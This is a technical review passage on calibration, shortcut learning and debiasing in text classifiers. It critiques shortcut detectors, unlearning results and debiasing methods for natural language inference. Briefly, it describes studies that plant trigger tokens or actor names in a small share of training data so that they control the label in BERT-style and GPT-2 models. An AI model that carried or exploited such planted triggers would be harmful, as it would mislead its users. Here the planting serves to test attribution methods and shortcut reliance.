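If 85 per cent of the patients to whom a model gives a score of 0.9 are ill in one hospital and 95 per cent are in another, the score probably depends on something that differs between the hospitals, such as marks that technicians leave on X-rays.

The first result connects this condition to invariance, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same share of positive cases in every domain. A classifier that is calibrated on every domain is invariant. An invariant classifier may be miscalibrated, but a single correction will calibrate it everywhere. Removing a spurious feature can therefore allow one recalibration to hold across domains, but the model still has to be recalibrated, as with the averaged model and its confidence of 0.58.

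The second result says when calibration on the training domains rules out spurious features altogether. It has strict conditions:

- The classifier is linear, and the features follow Gaussian distributions given the label.
- There are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features.
- The domains differ enough from one another. A randomly chosen set almost always does.
- Calibration is exact and holds for the full distributions, not only for a finite sample.

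Under these conditions the classifier must give every spurious feature a weight of zero, and it stays calibrated in new domains of the same type. Wald and colleagues regard the theory as motivation for their method rather than a full justification. A trivial model can also satisfy their condition. If both labels are equally common in every domain, a model that always reports 0.5 is calibrated on all of them, so the test must also require accuracy.

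In the two-feature set-up, their training penalty for miscalibration on each domain is zero only for the model that uses just the core feature and the model whose prediction is constant. An earlier method with the same aim, invariant risk minimisation, can do worse than ordinary training in this set-up. It is meant to learn a representation on which the same predictor is the best choice in every domain. Kamath and colleagues examined its practical version with two training domains, where shape was right 90 per cent of the time in both and colour was right 80 per cent of the time in one and 75 per cent in the other. The resulting model relied on colour more than an ordinarily trained one did. After the colour link reversed, its loss was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone. An intervention designed to remove a spurious feature may therefore increase the model's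 reliance on it, so a study of debiasing has to check that the reliance fell.

Wald and colleagues measured accuracy in new domains on real data. Their penalty raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained tumour classifier on an unseen hospital from 66.7 to 75.8 per cent. In toxic-comment detection, with demographic groups as the domains, accuracy across groups rose from 63.7 to 80.4 per cent. Recalibration alone reached 77.0 per cent here, using isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from old scores to new ones, on data pooled from all the groups. So a correction that left the network unchanged produced about 13 of the 17 points, presumably by moving scores across the threshold between toxic and non-toxic.

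Pooled recalibration can still leave each domain miscalibrated. If half of the examples come from the training population and half from the population where the spurious feature is a coin flip, pooled recalibration assigns a confidence of 0.91 when the features agree. The true rates are 0.99 in the training population and 0.80 in the other.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) shows that splitting a single domain's data into groups can replace the use of several domains only if the groups take the label into account. An ideal model is always calibrated within groups that depend on the inputs alone. The model in the worked example is calibrated in training both when the features agree and when they disagree, although it always follows the spurious feature.

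The overconfidence shows up when examples are grouped into bias-aligned ones, where the spurious feature points to the right label, and bias-conflicting ones, where it points to the wrong label. Bias-conflicting examples make up 5 per cent of the training data in the worked example. The original model gets none of them right, at an average confidence of 0.86, while the core-only model gets 80 per cent right at a confidence of 0.8. Giving each bias-conflicting example a weight of 10 and each bias-aligned example a weight of about 0.53 produces a training population in which the spurious feature is right half the time. Wu and colleagues prove that a model that stays calibrated under all such reweightings is invariant across the corresponding populations, and that approximate calibration gives approximate invariance. To apply this, a researcher has to know which populations to prepare for and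 have enough bias-conflicting examples to measure calibration on them.

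## Low calibration error alongside shortcuts in fine-tuned and unlearned models

As the two-feature case showed, a model can follow a spurious feature and still have an ECE of zero on its training data. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this combination in text classifiers and made the stronger claim that better calibrated models rely more on shortcuts. Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, extended the claim to machine unlearning, in which developers alter a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data. Both studies identify shortcuts with the same kind of detector, so their conclusions depend on what it detects.

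### How the detector flags a prediction

The detector combines two scores. One estimates how much each token contributed to a single prediction, and the other measures how strongly a token is associated with a label across the whole dataset. If a token ranks high on both, the detector flags the prediction as driven by a shortcut.

The first score is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. It compares the actual input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information. For text the baseline is usually a row of zeros in place of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up how sensitive the output is to each part of the input along the way. For a model output $F$, an input $x$ and a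 baseline $x'$, part $i$ of the input receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The gradient at an input can be zero even when the input affected the output. Suppose the output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output has risen from 0 to 1 since the baseline of $x = 0$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. The integrated gradients scores for all parts of an input always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

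The second score is local mutual information (LMI). For a word $w$ and a label $y$,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)},$$

where $p(w,y)$ is the share of word occurrences in the dataset that are $w$ in an example labelled $y$. The logarithm measures how much the word raises the chance of the label, and the factor in front gives common words more weight. Take 100,000 words of film reviews, half from positive reviews. An exclamation mark that appears 1,000 times, 600 of them in positive reviews, scores 0.006 × log 1.2, or about 0.0011. If "awesome" appears 50 times, 49 of them in positive reviews, it scores about 0.0003. The exclamation mark ranks higher even though it is a much poorer guide to the label.

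Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) used both scores in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*. For each label, they took the 5 per cent of words with the highest LMI, which they call the head of the distribution. These were mostly function words, punctuation, numbers and negations. They then checked whether either of the two words with the highest integrated-gradients scores was in the head.

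Bihani and Rayz widened the check from two tokens to three, and Shukla and Modi widened it to ten. Checking more tokens can by itself change the result considerably. Du and colleagues applied the test to BERT, a text model from 2018. On a natural language inference dataset, 25.3 per cent of examples had their top word in the head. The share rose to 51.3 per cent with the top two words and 66.0 per cent with the top three. On a fact-checking dataset, the shares were 10.8, 26.9 and 31.4 per cent.

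### Five models on eight tasks

Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned five pre-trained text models on eight classification tasks. Four are binary: whether a sentence is grammatical (COLA), whether a tweet is hateful, whether a tweet is ironic, and whether a film-review sentence is positive (SST-2). The other four have more than two labels: the topic of a news item (AG News), the emotion in a tweet, the sentiment of a tweet, and the kind of answer a question asks for (TREC). Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of predictions the detector flagged, followed by ECE.

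| Task | ALBERT | BART | BERT | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLA | 51.3 / 0.16 | 54.0 / 0.22 | 66.7 / 0.11 | 54.1 / 0.22 | 59.2 / 0.15 |
| Hate | 91.7 / 0.42 | 94.3 / 0.47 | 95.4 / 0.36 | 95.4 / 0.48 | 91.6 / 0.37 |
| Irony | 80.0 / 0.29 | 72.2 / 0.31 | 71.7 / 0.15 | 86.1 / 0.35 | 83.8 / 0.14 |
| SST-2 | 85.0 / 0.44 | 83.8 / 0.45 | 88.9 / 0.44 | 84.9 / 0.47 | 84.5 / 0.45 |
| AG News | 92.1 / 0.01 | 95.9 / 0.01 | 97.2 / 0.01 | 96.5 / 0.01 | 95.5 / 0.01 |
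| Emotion | 79.4 / 0.08 | 68.5 / 0.04 | 77.6 / 0.09 | 75.1 / 0.03 | 71.4 / 0.11 |
| Sentiment | 84.8 / 0.04 | 76.9 / 0.06 | 80.5 / 0.02 | 75.3 / 0.09 | 72.9 / 0.03 |
| TREC | 93.6 / 0.05 | 91.2 / 0.02 | 97.4 / 0.39 | 95.2 / 0.03 | 84.5 / 0.11 |

They conclude from these results that models with lower ECE tend to rely more on shortcuts. They report that BERT and RoBERTa have more flagged predictions and better calibration than DeBERTa and BART.

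The table gives little support to this claim. Contrary to the claim, RoBERTa has the lowest ECE averaged over the eight tasks (0.17) and the second-lowest flagged share (80 per cent), while DeBERTa has the highest ECE (0.21) and the second-highest flagged share (83 per cent). Across the five models, flagged share and ECE correlate negatively, as the claim implies, on COLA, SST-2 and Sentiment, but positively on Hate, Irony, Emotion and TREC. The correlation can't be calculated for AG News because every ECE there is 0.01. Over all 40 cells, the correlation is slightly positive, at about 0.14.

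Each task has only five models, so one outlier can change the sign of the correlation. In TREC the outlier is BERT, which has the highest flagged share and by far the highest ECE. Without BERT, the correlation in TREC would be about −0.8. However, that figure depends on RoBERTa, whose flagged share is 84.52 per cent on both TREC and SST-2, so one of the two values may be a copying error.

Bihani and Rayz base their claim mainly on a ratio, which they call the shortcut trade-off:

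$$T_{sc} = \frac{F_1}{P_{sc}},$$

where $P_{sc}$ is the flagged share and $F_1$ is an accuracy-like score that balances missed cases against false alarms. They read a low ratio as heavy reliance on shortcuts. But the ratio also falls when a model is simply bad at the task. On Irony, RoBERTa has a ratio of 0.40 and the lowest ECE of the five, so it looks like a well-calibrated model that leans on shortcuts. DeBERTa has a ratio of 0.75 and the highest ECE. Multiplying each ratio by the flagged share recovers the F1 scores, about 34 for RoBERTa and 65 for DeBERTa. The detector flagged DeBERTa slightly more often. RoBERTa's ratio is lower because it did much worse at detecting irony.

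### What a flag means

The detector cannot distinguish spurious features from genuine ones, because both correlate with the label. In Bihani and Rayz's example, "This is awesome!", it flags both "!" and "awesome". They consider "!" the less dependable cue because it can accompany any strong feeling, whereas "awesome" has a fairly stable positive meaning. They also acknowledge that "President" and "Minister", which often mark world news, can be genuine cues. A prediction that uses only "awesome" still counts towards the flagged share, as does one that uses only "!".

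They do separate the two cases elsewhere. They call a flagged prediction lexicon-cued if at least one of its flagged tokens is a content word, and grammar-cued if all of them are function words or punctuation. Lexicon-cued predictions were more common on AG News, SST-2 and TREC, and grammar-cued ones on Hate and Irony. The grammar-cued share would be a better measure of spurious features, but still an imperfect one, because function words such as "who" and "where" in TREC indicate what kind of answer a question requires.

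The detector also flags many predictions by chance. Bihani and Rayz treat anything above 50 per cent as more than chance, but the chance rate depends on how many of the words in a text belong to the head. If that proportion is $h$ and the attribution scores were random, the probability that at least one of the top $k$ tokens belongs to the head would be

$$1 - (1 - h)^k.$$

If half of the words are in the head and three tokens are checked, this is 88 per cent. A high value of $h$ is plausible because LMI tends to give common words higher scores. The check is even easier to pass on short texts. For example, "What do bats eat?", a TREC question that a model misclassified, has five tokens including the question mark, so the top three are more than half of them.

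If the detector measured learnt shortcuts, the flagged share should be low before fine-tuning, when the model has had no chance to learn the cues in the task's training data. Bihani and Rayz found that the share fell after fine-tuning for some models, especially on COLA. They suggest that COLA's words appear in more varied contexts. That may explain why fine-tuning adds few shortcuts, but not why the share was higher beforehand.

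Integrated gradients may not identify shortcuts reliably. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods by inserting artificial tokens that determined the label into part of the training data. The resulting models scored nearly 100 per cent on examples labelled by those tokens, compared with 50 per cent for models trained without the planted data, so an accurate attribution method should rank the tokens first. Some popular configurations failed to, even for simple shortcuts, and details such as the choice of baseline affected the results. In one film-review sentence, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling score.

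Du and colleagues also reduce the scores across each word's embedding to the length of the vector they form. This length is never negative, so a word that pushed the model away from its answer can rank as high as one that pushed it towards that answer. A more recent debiasing method, *DBR* (2025), does not use LMI and treats the most highly attributed tokens as shortcuts, which makes it even harder to exclude genuine cues.

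Du and colleagues retrained BERT with softer target probabilities on flagged examples, and accuracy on a test set built to defeat simple word cues rose from 75.4 to 76.6 per cent. When they shuffled a fuller shortcut score among the examples and used that to soften the targets instead, accuracy fell to 73.7 per cent. On a second test set, for reliance on word overlap, the shuffled scores also helped, but by 3 points instead of 5. These gains suggest that flagged examples contain more shortcuts than average. They don't show that any particular flagged prediction depends on a shortcut, or that 90 per cent of a model's predictions do.

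### An anomaly in the two-label tasks

The ECE figures have a separate problem. On SST-2, the F1 scores recovered from the ratio are between about 90 and 95 per cent, while ECE is between 0.44 and 0.47. With two labels, a model's confidence in its chosen label cannot be below 0.5. If accuracy is close to F1, as it should be when the labels are nearly balanced, giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would produce an ECE of about 0.40 for ALBERT and about 0.44 for BART. The reported values are higher, at 0.44 and 0.45.

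For all five models, the reported ECE is slightly higher than even this extreme case would produce. To reach that ECE, almost every confidence would have to be near 0.5, with wrong answers tending to receive higher confidence than right ones. Fine-tuned classifiers rarely behave like this, and Bihani and Rayz report that fine-tuning raised confidence on both right and wrong answers.

A simple coding error would explain the numbers. Suppose the code used the probability of the positive label as the confidence for every example, including those the model labelled negative. A negative answer given with 95 per cent confidence would then count as having a confidence of 0.05. If a model is 95 per cent confident in every answer, is right 92 per cent of the time for each label, and gives both labels equally often, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.03 for positive answers and 0.87 for negative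 ones. The calculated ECE is then 0.45 instead of the true 0.03.

This is an inference from the published figures, and the paper does not report such an error. It fits the rest of the table, where ECE averages 0.32 on the four two-label tasks and 0.06 on the other four. Bihani and Rayz argue that models use shortcuts heavily on both Hate and AG News, and that ECE is high only on Hate because the shortcuts there lead to wrong answers. If the inference is correct, half of the table contains no usable calibration results, and this contrast between the two tasks is unsupported. Accuracy is still much lower on Hate, with F1 scores of about 62 compared with about 94 on AG News, but the size of the calibration gap would be unknown.

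They also say, incorrectly, that ECE does not penalise answers that are right but underconfident. Their example is DeBERTa, which has similar F1 scores on TREC and AG News (94.1 and 95.0) and low ECE on both, although many of its TREC answers are underconfident. ECE can still be as low as 0.03 if such answers are few or only slightly underconfident.

### Calibration and flags after unlearning

Shukla and Modi's unlearning study avoids the problem with two-label tasks by giving each question four answer options, in random order, and measuring confidence as the probability of the option the model chose. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and a multiple-choice version of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The model can know about these authors only from fine-tuning.

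The researchers fine-tuned the model on the full dataset, then used four methods to try to remove what it had learned about the authors who make up 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the examples to be forgotten. Gradient difference does the same while continuing ordinary training on the retained data. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to avoid the original answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a different reply. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the original model on the retained data alone. This reference model represents perfect unlearning because it was not trained on the data to be forgotten.

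The results below are for questions about the authors the model was supposed to remember. Each cell gives accuracy (%), ECE and flagged share (%).

| Model | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.3 / 0.519 / 80.0 | 26.0 / 0.523 / 80.0 | 26.6 / 0.516 / 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned on everything | 68.3 / 0.040 / 85.0 | 68.7 / 0.040 / 85.0 | 69.4 / 0.039 / 85.0 |
| Reference model | 66.3 / 0.047 / 87.5 | 69.3 / 0.032 / 92.5 | 63.9 / 0.038 / 90.0 |
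| Gradient ascent | 57.9 / 0.032 / 87.5 | 51.9 / 0.108 / 90.0 | 23.5 / 0.209 / 92.5 |
| Gradient difference | 59.1 / 0.026 / 85.0 | 51.1 / 0.100 / 87.5 | 47.6 / 0.133 / 92.5 |
| NPO | 58.2 / 0.029 / 85.0 | 54.0 / 0.083 / 90.0 | 52.7 / 0.101 / 92.5 |
| DPO | 56.9 / 0.033 / 85.0 | 50.7 / 0.046 / 87.5 | 48.3 / 0.052 / 92.5 |

Shukla and Modi conclude that unlearned models stay well calibrated while relying more on shortcuts. The calibration claim holds when the model forgets 1 per cent of the data, where all four unlearning methods have a slightly lower ECE than the fully fine-tuned model. When the model forgets 10 per cent, the claim holds only for DPO. Gradient ascent then has an ECE of 0.209, and its accuracy is below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

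With DPO, accuracy fell by 21 points at the 10 per cent setting while ECE rose by only 0.013, so confidence must have fallen about as much as accuracy. The Brier score, summed here over all four options, reflects the lost accuracy that ECE doesn't measure. It rose from 0.410 to 0.648, not far from the 0.75 of a uniform guess.

Calibration on the forgotten authors is harder to judge because the sets are small. The 1 per cent set has about 40 questions, and the fully fine-tuned model's ECE on it is 0.174 with 10 bins and 0.298 with 100. On the large set that remains after removing 10 per cent, the same change in bins raises the model's ECE only from 0.039 to 0.051.

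The evidence for greater reliance on shortcuts is weaker. Every share of predictions that the detector flagged in the study is a multiple of 2.5 per cent, as it would be for a sample of 40. Accuracy on the 5 per cent forget set moves in steps of half a point, which implies about 200 questions, so the detector apparently ran on only about 40 of them. If so, the largest rise that Shukla and Modi emphasise, 7.5 points for DPO on the retained data, amounts to three predictions. If both models answered the same 40 questions and only three flags changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

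The rise is hard to attribute to unlearning, because the reference model went through no unlearning and still has a higher flagged share on the retained data than all four unlearned models at the 5 per cent setting. At 10 per cent its share is 2.5 points lower, a difference of about one prediction. On the forgotten authors at the 1 per cent setting, the reference model and all four unlearned models have a share of 82.5 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for the model before unlearning.

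Most of the flagged share was present before any fine-tuning. At that point accuracy was near chance, and the detector already flagged 80 per cent of the model's predictions on the retained data and 85 per cent on the forgotten data. Shukla and Modi point out that this model cannot exploit cues specific to TOFU, which implies that the detector flags at least 80 per cent of predictions without them. Such a high rate is unsurprising because the detector checks ten tokens. If a fifth of the words in a question and its options belong to the head, ten random tokens include at least one of them 89 per cent of the time.

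Shukla and Modi anticipate part of this criticism. They use the flagged share only to compare models, and they report that other cut-offs shift all the models' shares in the same direction without changing their order. They also argue that a flagged word in TOFU is unlikely to be a genuine cue, because the facts needed for an answer concern one author's name, works or birthplace, and such words are too rare to have high LMI across the dataset. This is a fair answer to the "awesome" problem. But with about 40 predictions per model, the order of the models is uncertain.

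Their argument also doesn't show that the flagged word decided the answer. In their published example, the question is how an author's family background influenced his writing about parenting, and the detector flags "does" and "about". A flag requires only one of the ten tokens to belong to the head, so the model may have used those words to understand the question and the author's name to answer it. The model answered correctly, as it did in all four examples they print.

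It is also unclear how "does" could act as a shortcut here. The LMI calculation uses the letter of the correct option as the label, and the options are in random order, so a word in the question can correlate with a particular letter only by coincidence.

### Testing for a shortcut directly

Changing only the suspected cue in a text gives much clearer evidence. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted two actors' names in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They then replaced the actor's name in test reviews with the planted name from the opposite class. Accuracy fell from 84.1 to 54.3 per cent on positive reviews and from 69.9 to 33.4 per cent on negative ones. When the planted names appeared in 1 per cent of the training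 reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained the misleading name.

Attribution can still help choose which words to change. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses it to select edits, then checks whether the predictions change, and describes models that rely too heavily on named entities and topical keywords. Editing a calibrated classifier's inputs in the same way would show whether its confidence stays high on examples where the cue misleads. Neither study of calibration and shortcuts measured this.

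Those studies still support a narrower claim than either makes: low ECE on familiar data does not show that a model avoids shortcuts. All five models that Bihani and Rayz tested have an ECE of 0.01 on AG News, yet some of their mistakes seem to come from a shortcut. One model classified a report about American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news. Such mistakes barely affect ECE while they are rare, but they could become common in a collection with more political news about oil producers.

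Neither study removed a spurious feature. Bihani and Rayz compared models that differ in architecture and pre-training, and the unlearning methods targeted facts about invented authors but left words such as "does" in the questions. To test whether a model becomes better calibrated when it stops relying on a cue, experiments would need to train that reliance away.

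## Debiased training for natural language inference

Many attempts to train models not to rely on shortcuts use natural language inference, where a model labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. The usual training data is MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of nearly 400,000 pairs. Most of the results below come from BERT-base, which is far smaller than current language models.

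### The cues in MNLI and the HANS test

In MNLI, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise is usually entailed, and negation is associated with contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava found in *UNMASK* (2026) that the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when a pair contains "never". Many labels can also be predicted from the hypothesis alone. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier without the premises, and it labelled 63.8 per cent of the training pairs correctly, compared with about a third for guessing.

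A model does not necessarily use every cue in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit sentence pairs to remove a cue without changing the label. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with that cue fell. Of ten cues, BERT relied on nine and the later RoBERTa on six.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) in 2019 to expose reliance on word overlap. Every hypothesis in HANS reuses words from its premise, and half of the hypotheses do not follow. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, give an example of each kind that does not:

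| Kind | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 per cent on HANS and gets every bias-conflicting pair wrong.

HANS has only two labels, so researchers count both neutral and contradiction as "not entailment", as *Guide the Learner* (2023) explains. This complicates any measure of confidence. A model that gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25 answers "entailment", although the other two labels total 0.60. Adding those two probabilities first would change the answer to "not entailment".

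### Three ways to use a biased helper

All three methods start by training a deliberately weak helper model on the cue alone. For word overlap, the helper's inputs are a few numbers, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For cues in the hypothesis, the helper is a classifier whose only input is the hypothesis. Let $b_k$ be the helper's probability for label $k$, $p_k$ the main model's, and $c$ the correct label. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_c$.

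Example reweighting keeps this loss but changes how much each example counts. (Group DRO and Just Train Twice also reweight examples, but without a helper built around a known cue.) The version that Xiong and colleagues tested divides by the helper's probability for the correct label:

$$L_{\text{reweight}} = -\frac{1}{b_c}\log p_c.$$

An example that the helper gets badly wrong can therefore count many times as much as one it gets right.

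Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and scores the result:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}, \qquad L_{\text{product}} = -\log p'_c.$$

The helper stays fixed while the main model trains, and at test time the main model is used without it. A variant called learned-mixin raises the helper's probabilities to a power that the model learns to set for each example. Usage of the name varies, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies it to a method that computes a weight for each example from the helper's confidence.

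Utama and colleagues' own method, confidence regularization, changes the target instead. They first train a teacher, a copy of the main model, in the ordinary way. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities $t_k$ wherever the helper does well, and train the main model to reproduce the result:

$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_c}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_c}}, \qquad L_{\text{regularize}} = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k.$$

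The flattening is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each example, $T = 1/(1-b_c)$, where $b_c$ is the probability the helper gives the correct label. When $b_c$ is near 0, $T$ is close to 1 and the teacher's output barely changes. As $b_c$ approaches 1, the target approaches one third for each label.

### One training pair

Suppose every word of a hypothesis appears in the premise, and the correct label is entailment. The helper gives entailment a probability of 95 per cent and the other two labels 2.5 per cent each. The teacher gives entailment 98 per cent and the others 1 per cent each.

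Reweighting gives the example a weight of 1/0.95, or 1.05, and still trains the main model toward a probability of 100 per cent on entailment. With product of experts, a main model that gives each label one third already has a combined probability of 0.95 on entailment, so further training on the example can reduce the loss only a little. With confidence regularization, a temperature of 20 lowers the target for entailment from 98 to 39 per cent.

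The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the main model's score for entailment, depending on the probability the model already gives that label. The remaining probability is split equally between the other two labels. A negative number means training lowers the score.

| Method | At 33% | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reweighting | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
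| Product of experts | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.05 | −0.21 | −0.51 |

Only confidence regularization makes the main model less confident on this pair. Under product of experts, the pair has little effect on training, and reweighting acts through other pairs that share the cue. If the helper is calibrated, about 38 of 40 such pairs are entailments, one is neutral and one is a contradiction. Reweighting gives the neutral pair and the contradiction a weight of 40 each, and the 38 entailments a combined weight of 40. The three labels then have equal total weight, so a model that used only the cue would learn to give each label a probability of one third.

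Reweighting and product of experts still let the main model become confident if the rest of the sentence supports entailment, whereas the soft target of 39 per cent applies whether or not it does. A model that matched this target on all 38 entailed pairs would be severely underconfident on them. This affects a minority of MNLI examples, since Utama and colleagues' overlap helper assigns the correct label a probability above 80 per cent on only 12 per cent of training pairs. But soft targets also lower confidence where the cue is uninformative. If the helper assigns each label a probability of one third, the temperature is 1.5, which reduces a teacher's confidence from 98 to 91 per cent.

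### Accuracy on MNLI and HANS

All three methods improved BERT's accuracy on HANS by 7 to 8 points when the helper saw word overlap:

| Study | Training method | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.6 | 61.1 |
| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts | 83.0 | 69.2 |
| Utama and colleagues | Confidence regularization | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2 | 61.2 |
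| Xiong and colleagues | Reweighting | 82.5 | 68.4 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Product of experts | 82.8 | 68.1 |

Reweighting and product of experts lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.4 to 1.7 points, as we would expect when a model stops using a cue that still works there. When Utama and colleagues recombined the main model with its helper at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to its level under ordinary training, but HANS accuracy fell back. Confidence regularization avoided the loss on MNLI. Its gain on HANS came mostly from subsequence pairs (52.7 to 66.5 per cent) and constituent pairs (57.9 to 67.2), and very little from lexical overlap pairs (72.4 to 73.3).

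HANS scores are comparable only within a study. Ordinary BERT-base scores 62.9 per cent in *Guide the Learner* but 54.4 per cent in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022). This difference is as large as the gains from debiasing.

The gains were smaller with a helper that read only the hypothesis. Utama and colleagues tested on MNLI-hard, the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Ordinary BERT scored 76.8 per cent, confidence regularization 78.3 and product of experts 79.8.

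A higher average on a challenge set can also hide a loss on one of the labels. Utama and colleagues tested paraphrase detection on PAWS, where most question pairs share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. Ordinary BERT recognised 96.9 per cent of the true paraphrases but only 9.8 per cent of the false ones. With product of experts, these figures were 71.0 and 49.9 per cent, and with confidence regularization they were 91.0 and 19.8 per cent. Much of the change comes from answering "not a paraphrase" more often, which need not mean that the models understand the sentences better.

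### Calibration of the debiased model

Utama and colleagues also measured the calibration of the debiased models. They computed ECE on two MNLI development sets, one with the same genres of text as the training data (matched) and one with different genres (mismatched). The figures are in percentage points:

| Training method | ECE, matched | ECE, mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.0 | 8.5 |
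| Product of experts | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Two of the three debiased models are better calibrated than ordinary BERT, and learned-mixin is worse. Confidence regularization improves calibration the most, but this does not show that removing a shortcut helped. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, so if BERT was overconfident throughout, average confidence must have fallen by 3 or 4 points. Temperature scaling would also lower it. The soft targets also reduce confidence on pairs without a useful cue, which could account for the whole improvement.

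Utama and colleagues could have tested this with a comparison to a recalibrated BERT, but did not. They did train a model on the teacher's outputs without flattening them. It scored 64.4 per cent on HANS, so about 3 of the 8 points gained there did not depend on the helper. They reported only accuracy for that model, so the helper's effect on ECE is unknown.

MNLI is also the wrong dataset for measuring the benefit, because in the two-feature case overconfidence appeared only where the training correlation no longer held. The correlation between word overlap and entailment fails in HANS, but Utama and colleagues show only a histogram of confidence there, for the subsequence pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Their debiased model was less confident on these pairs than ordinary BERT, and its more confident answers were more likely to be right. General softening could again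 explain the lower confidence. It is harder to explain the second result that way, because softening alone doesn't make confident answers more accurate, but Utama and colleagues don't report an ECE or AUROC with the histogram.

Learning from a teacher does not reduce confidence by itself. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) combined several debiasing methods, including versions of product of experts, with ordinary distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's outputs. Across BERT and T5 models of various sizes, the distilled models tended to be more confident than models trained without a teacher, and accuracy on challenge sets such as HANS hardly changed on average. The paper reports confidence only as plotted distributions, which do not show how far it exceeded accuracy. Still, this evidence suggests that any gain in calibration from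 confidence regularization comes from the flattened targets, not from distillation.

### Calibration of the helper

The helper has a calibration of its own, and it affects what the main model learns. With unlimited data, reweighting and product of experts both lead to a main model whose probabilities are those of the ideal model divided by the helper's and rescaled to sum to one:

$$p_k \propto \frac{P(k \mid x)}{b_k}.$$

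In the two-feature case, the spurious feature is right 95 per cent of the time in training, so a calibrated helper gives odds of 19 to 1 for the label that feature indicates. When the two features agree, the ideal model's odds for that label are 76 to 1, and dividing by 19 leaves 4 to 1. When they disagree, the ideal model's odds for that label are 19 to 4, and dividing by 19 leaves 1 to 4. In both cases, the debiased model gives a probability of 0.8 to the label that the core feature indicates, as a model trained on the core feature alone would.

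If the helper states some other confidence, the division removes too little or too much. The table shows the debiased model after the spurious feature has become a coin flip, with ECE calculated from separate bins for agreement and disagreement:

| Helper's confidence (correct value 0.95) | Confidence, features agree | Confidence, features disagree | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 50% | 0.25 |
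| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 80% | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 50% | 0.26 |

If the helper is underconfident, with a confidence of 0.80, the main model still follows the spurious feature. If the helper is overconfident, at 0.99, the main model chooses the opposite of what the spurious feature indicates, even when the core feature agrees with the spurious one. Between about 0.83 and 0.99, the main model gives the same answers as it would with a perfect helper, but its confidence is wrong. Measuring only accuracy would miss this error.

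Xiong and colleagues prove a more general version of the effect on accuracy. They assume that the two labels are equally common and that core and spurious features are independent given the label. Once the helper's calibration error exceeds a threshold, further increases make the debiased model less likely to give the answer that the core features support. They also show that debiasing changes the best answer on ordinary data exactly when the helper gives that answer more probability than the ideal model does. An overconfident helper therefore also reduces accuracy on ordinary data.

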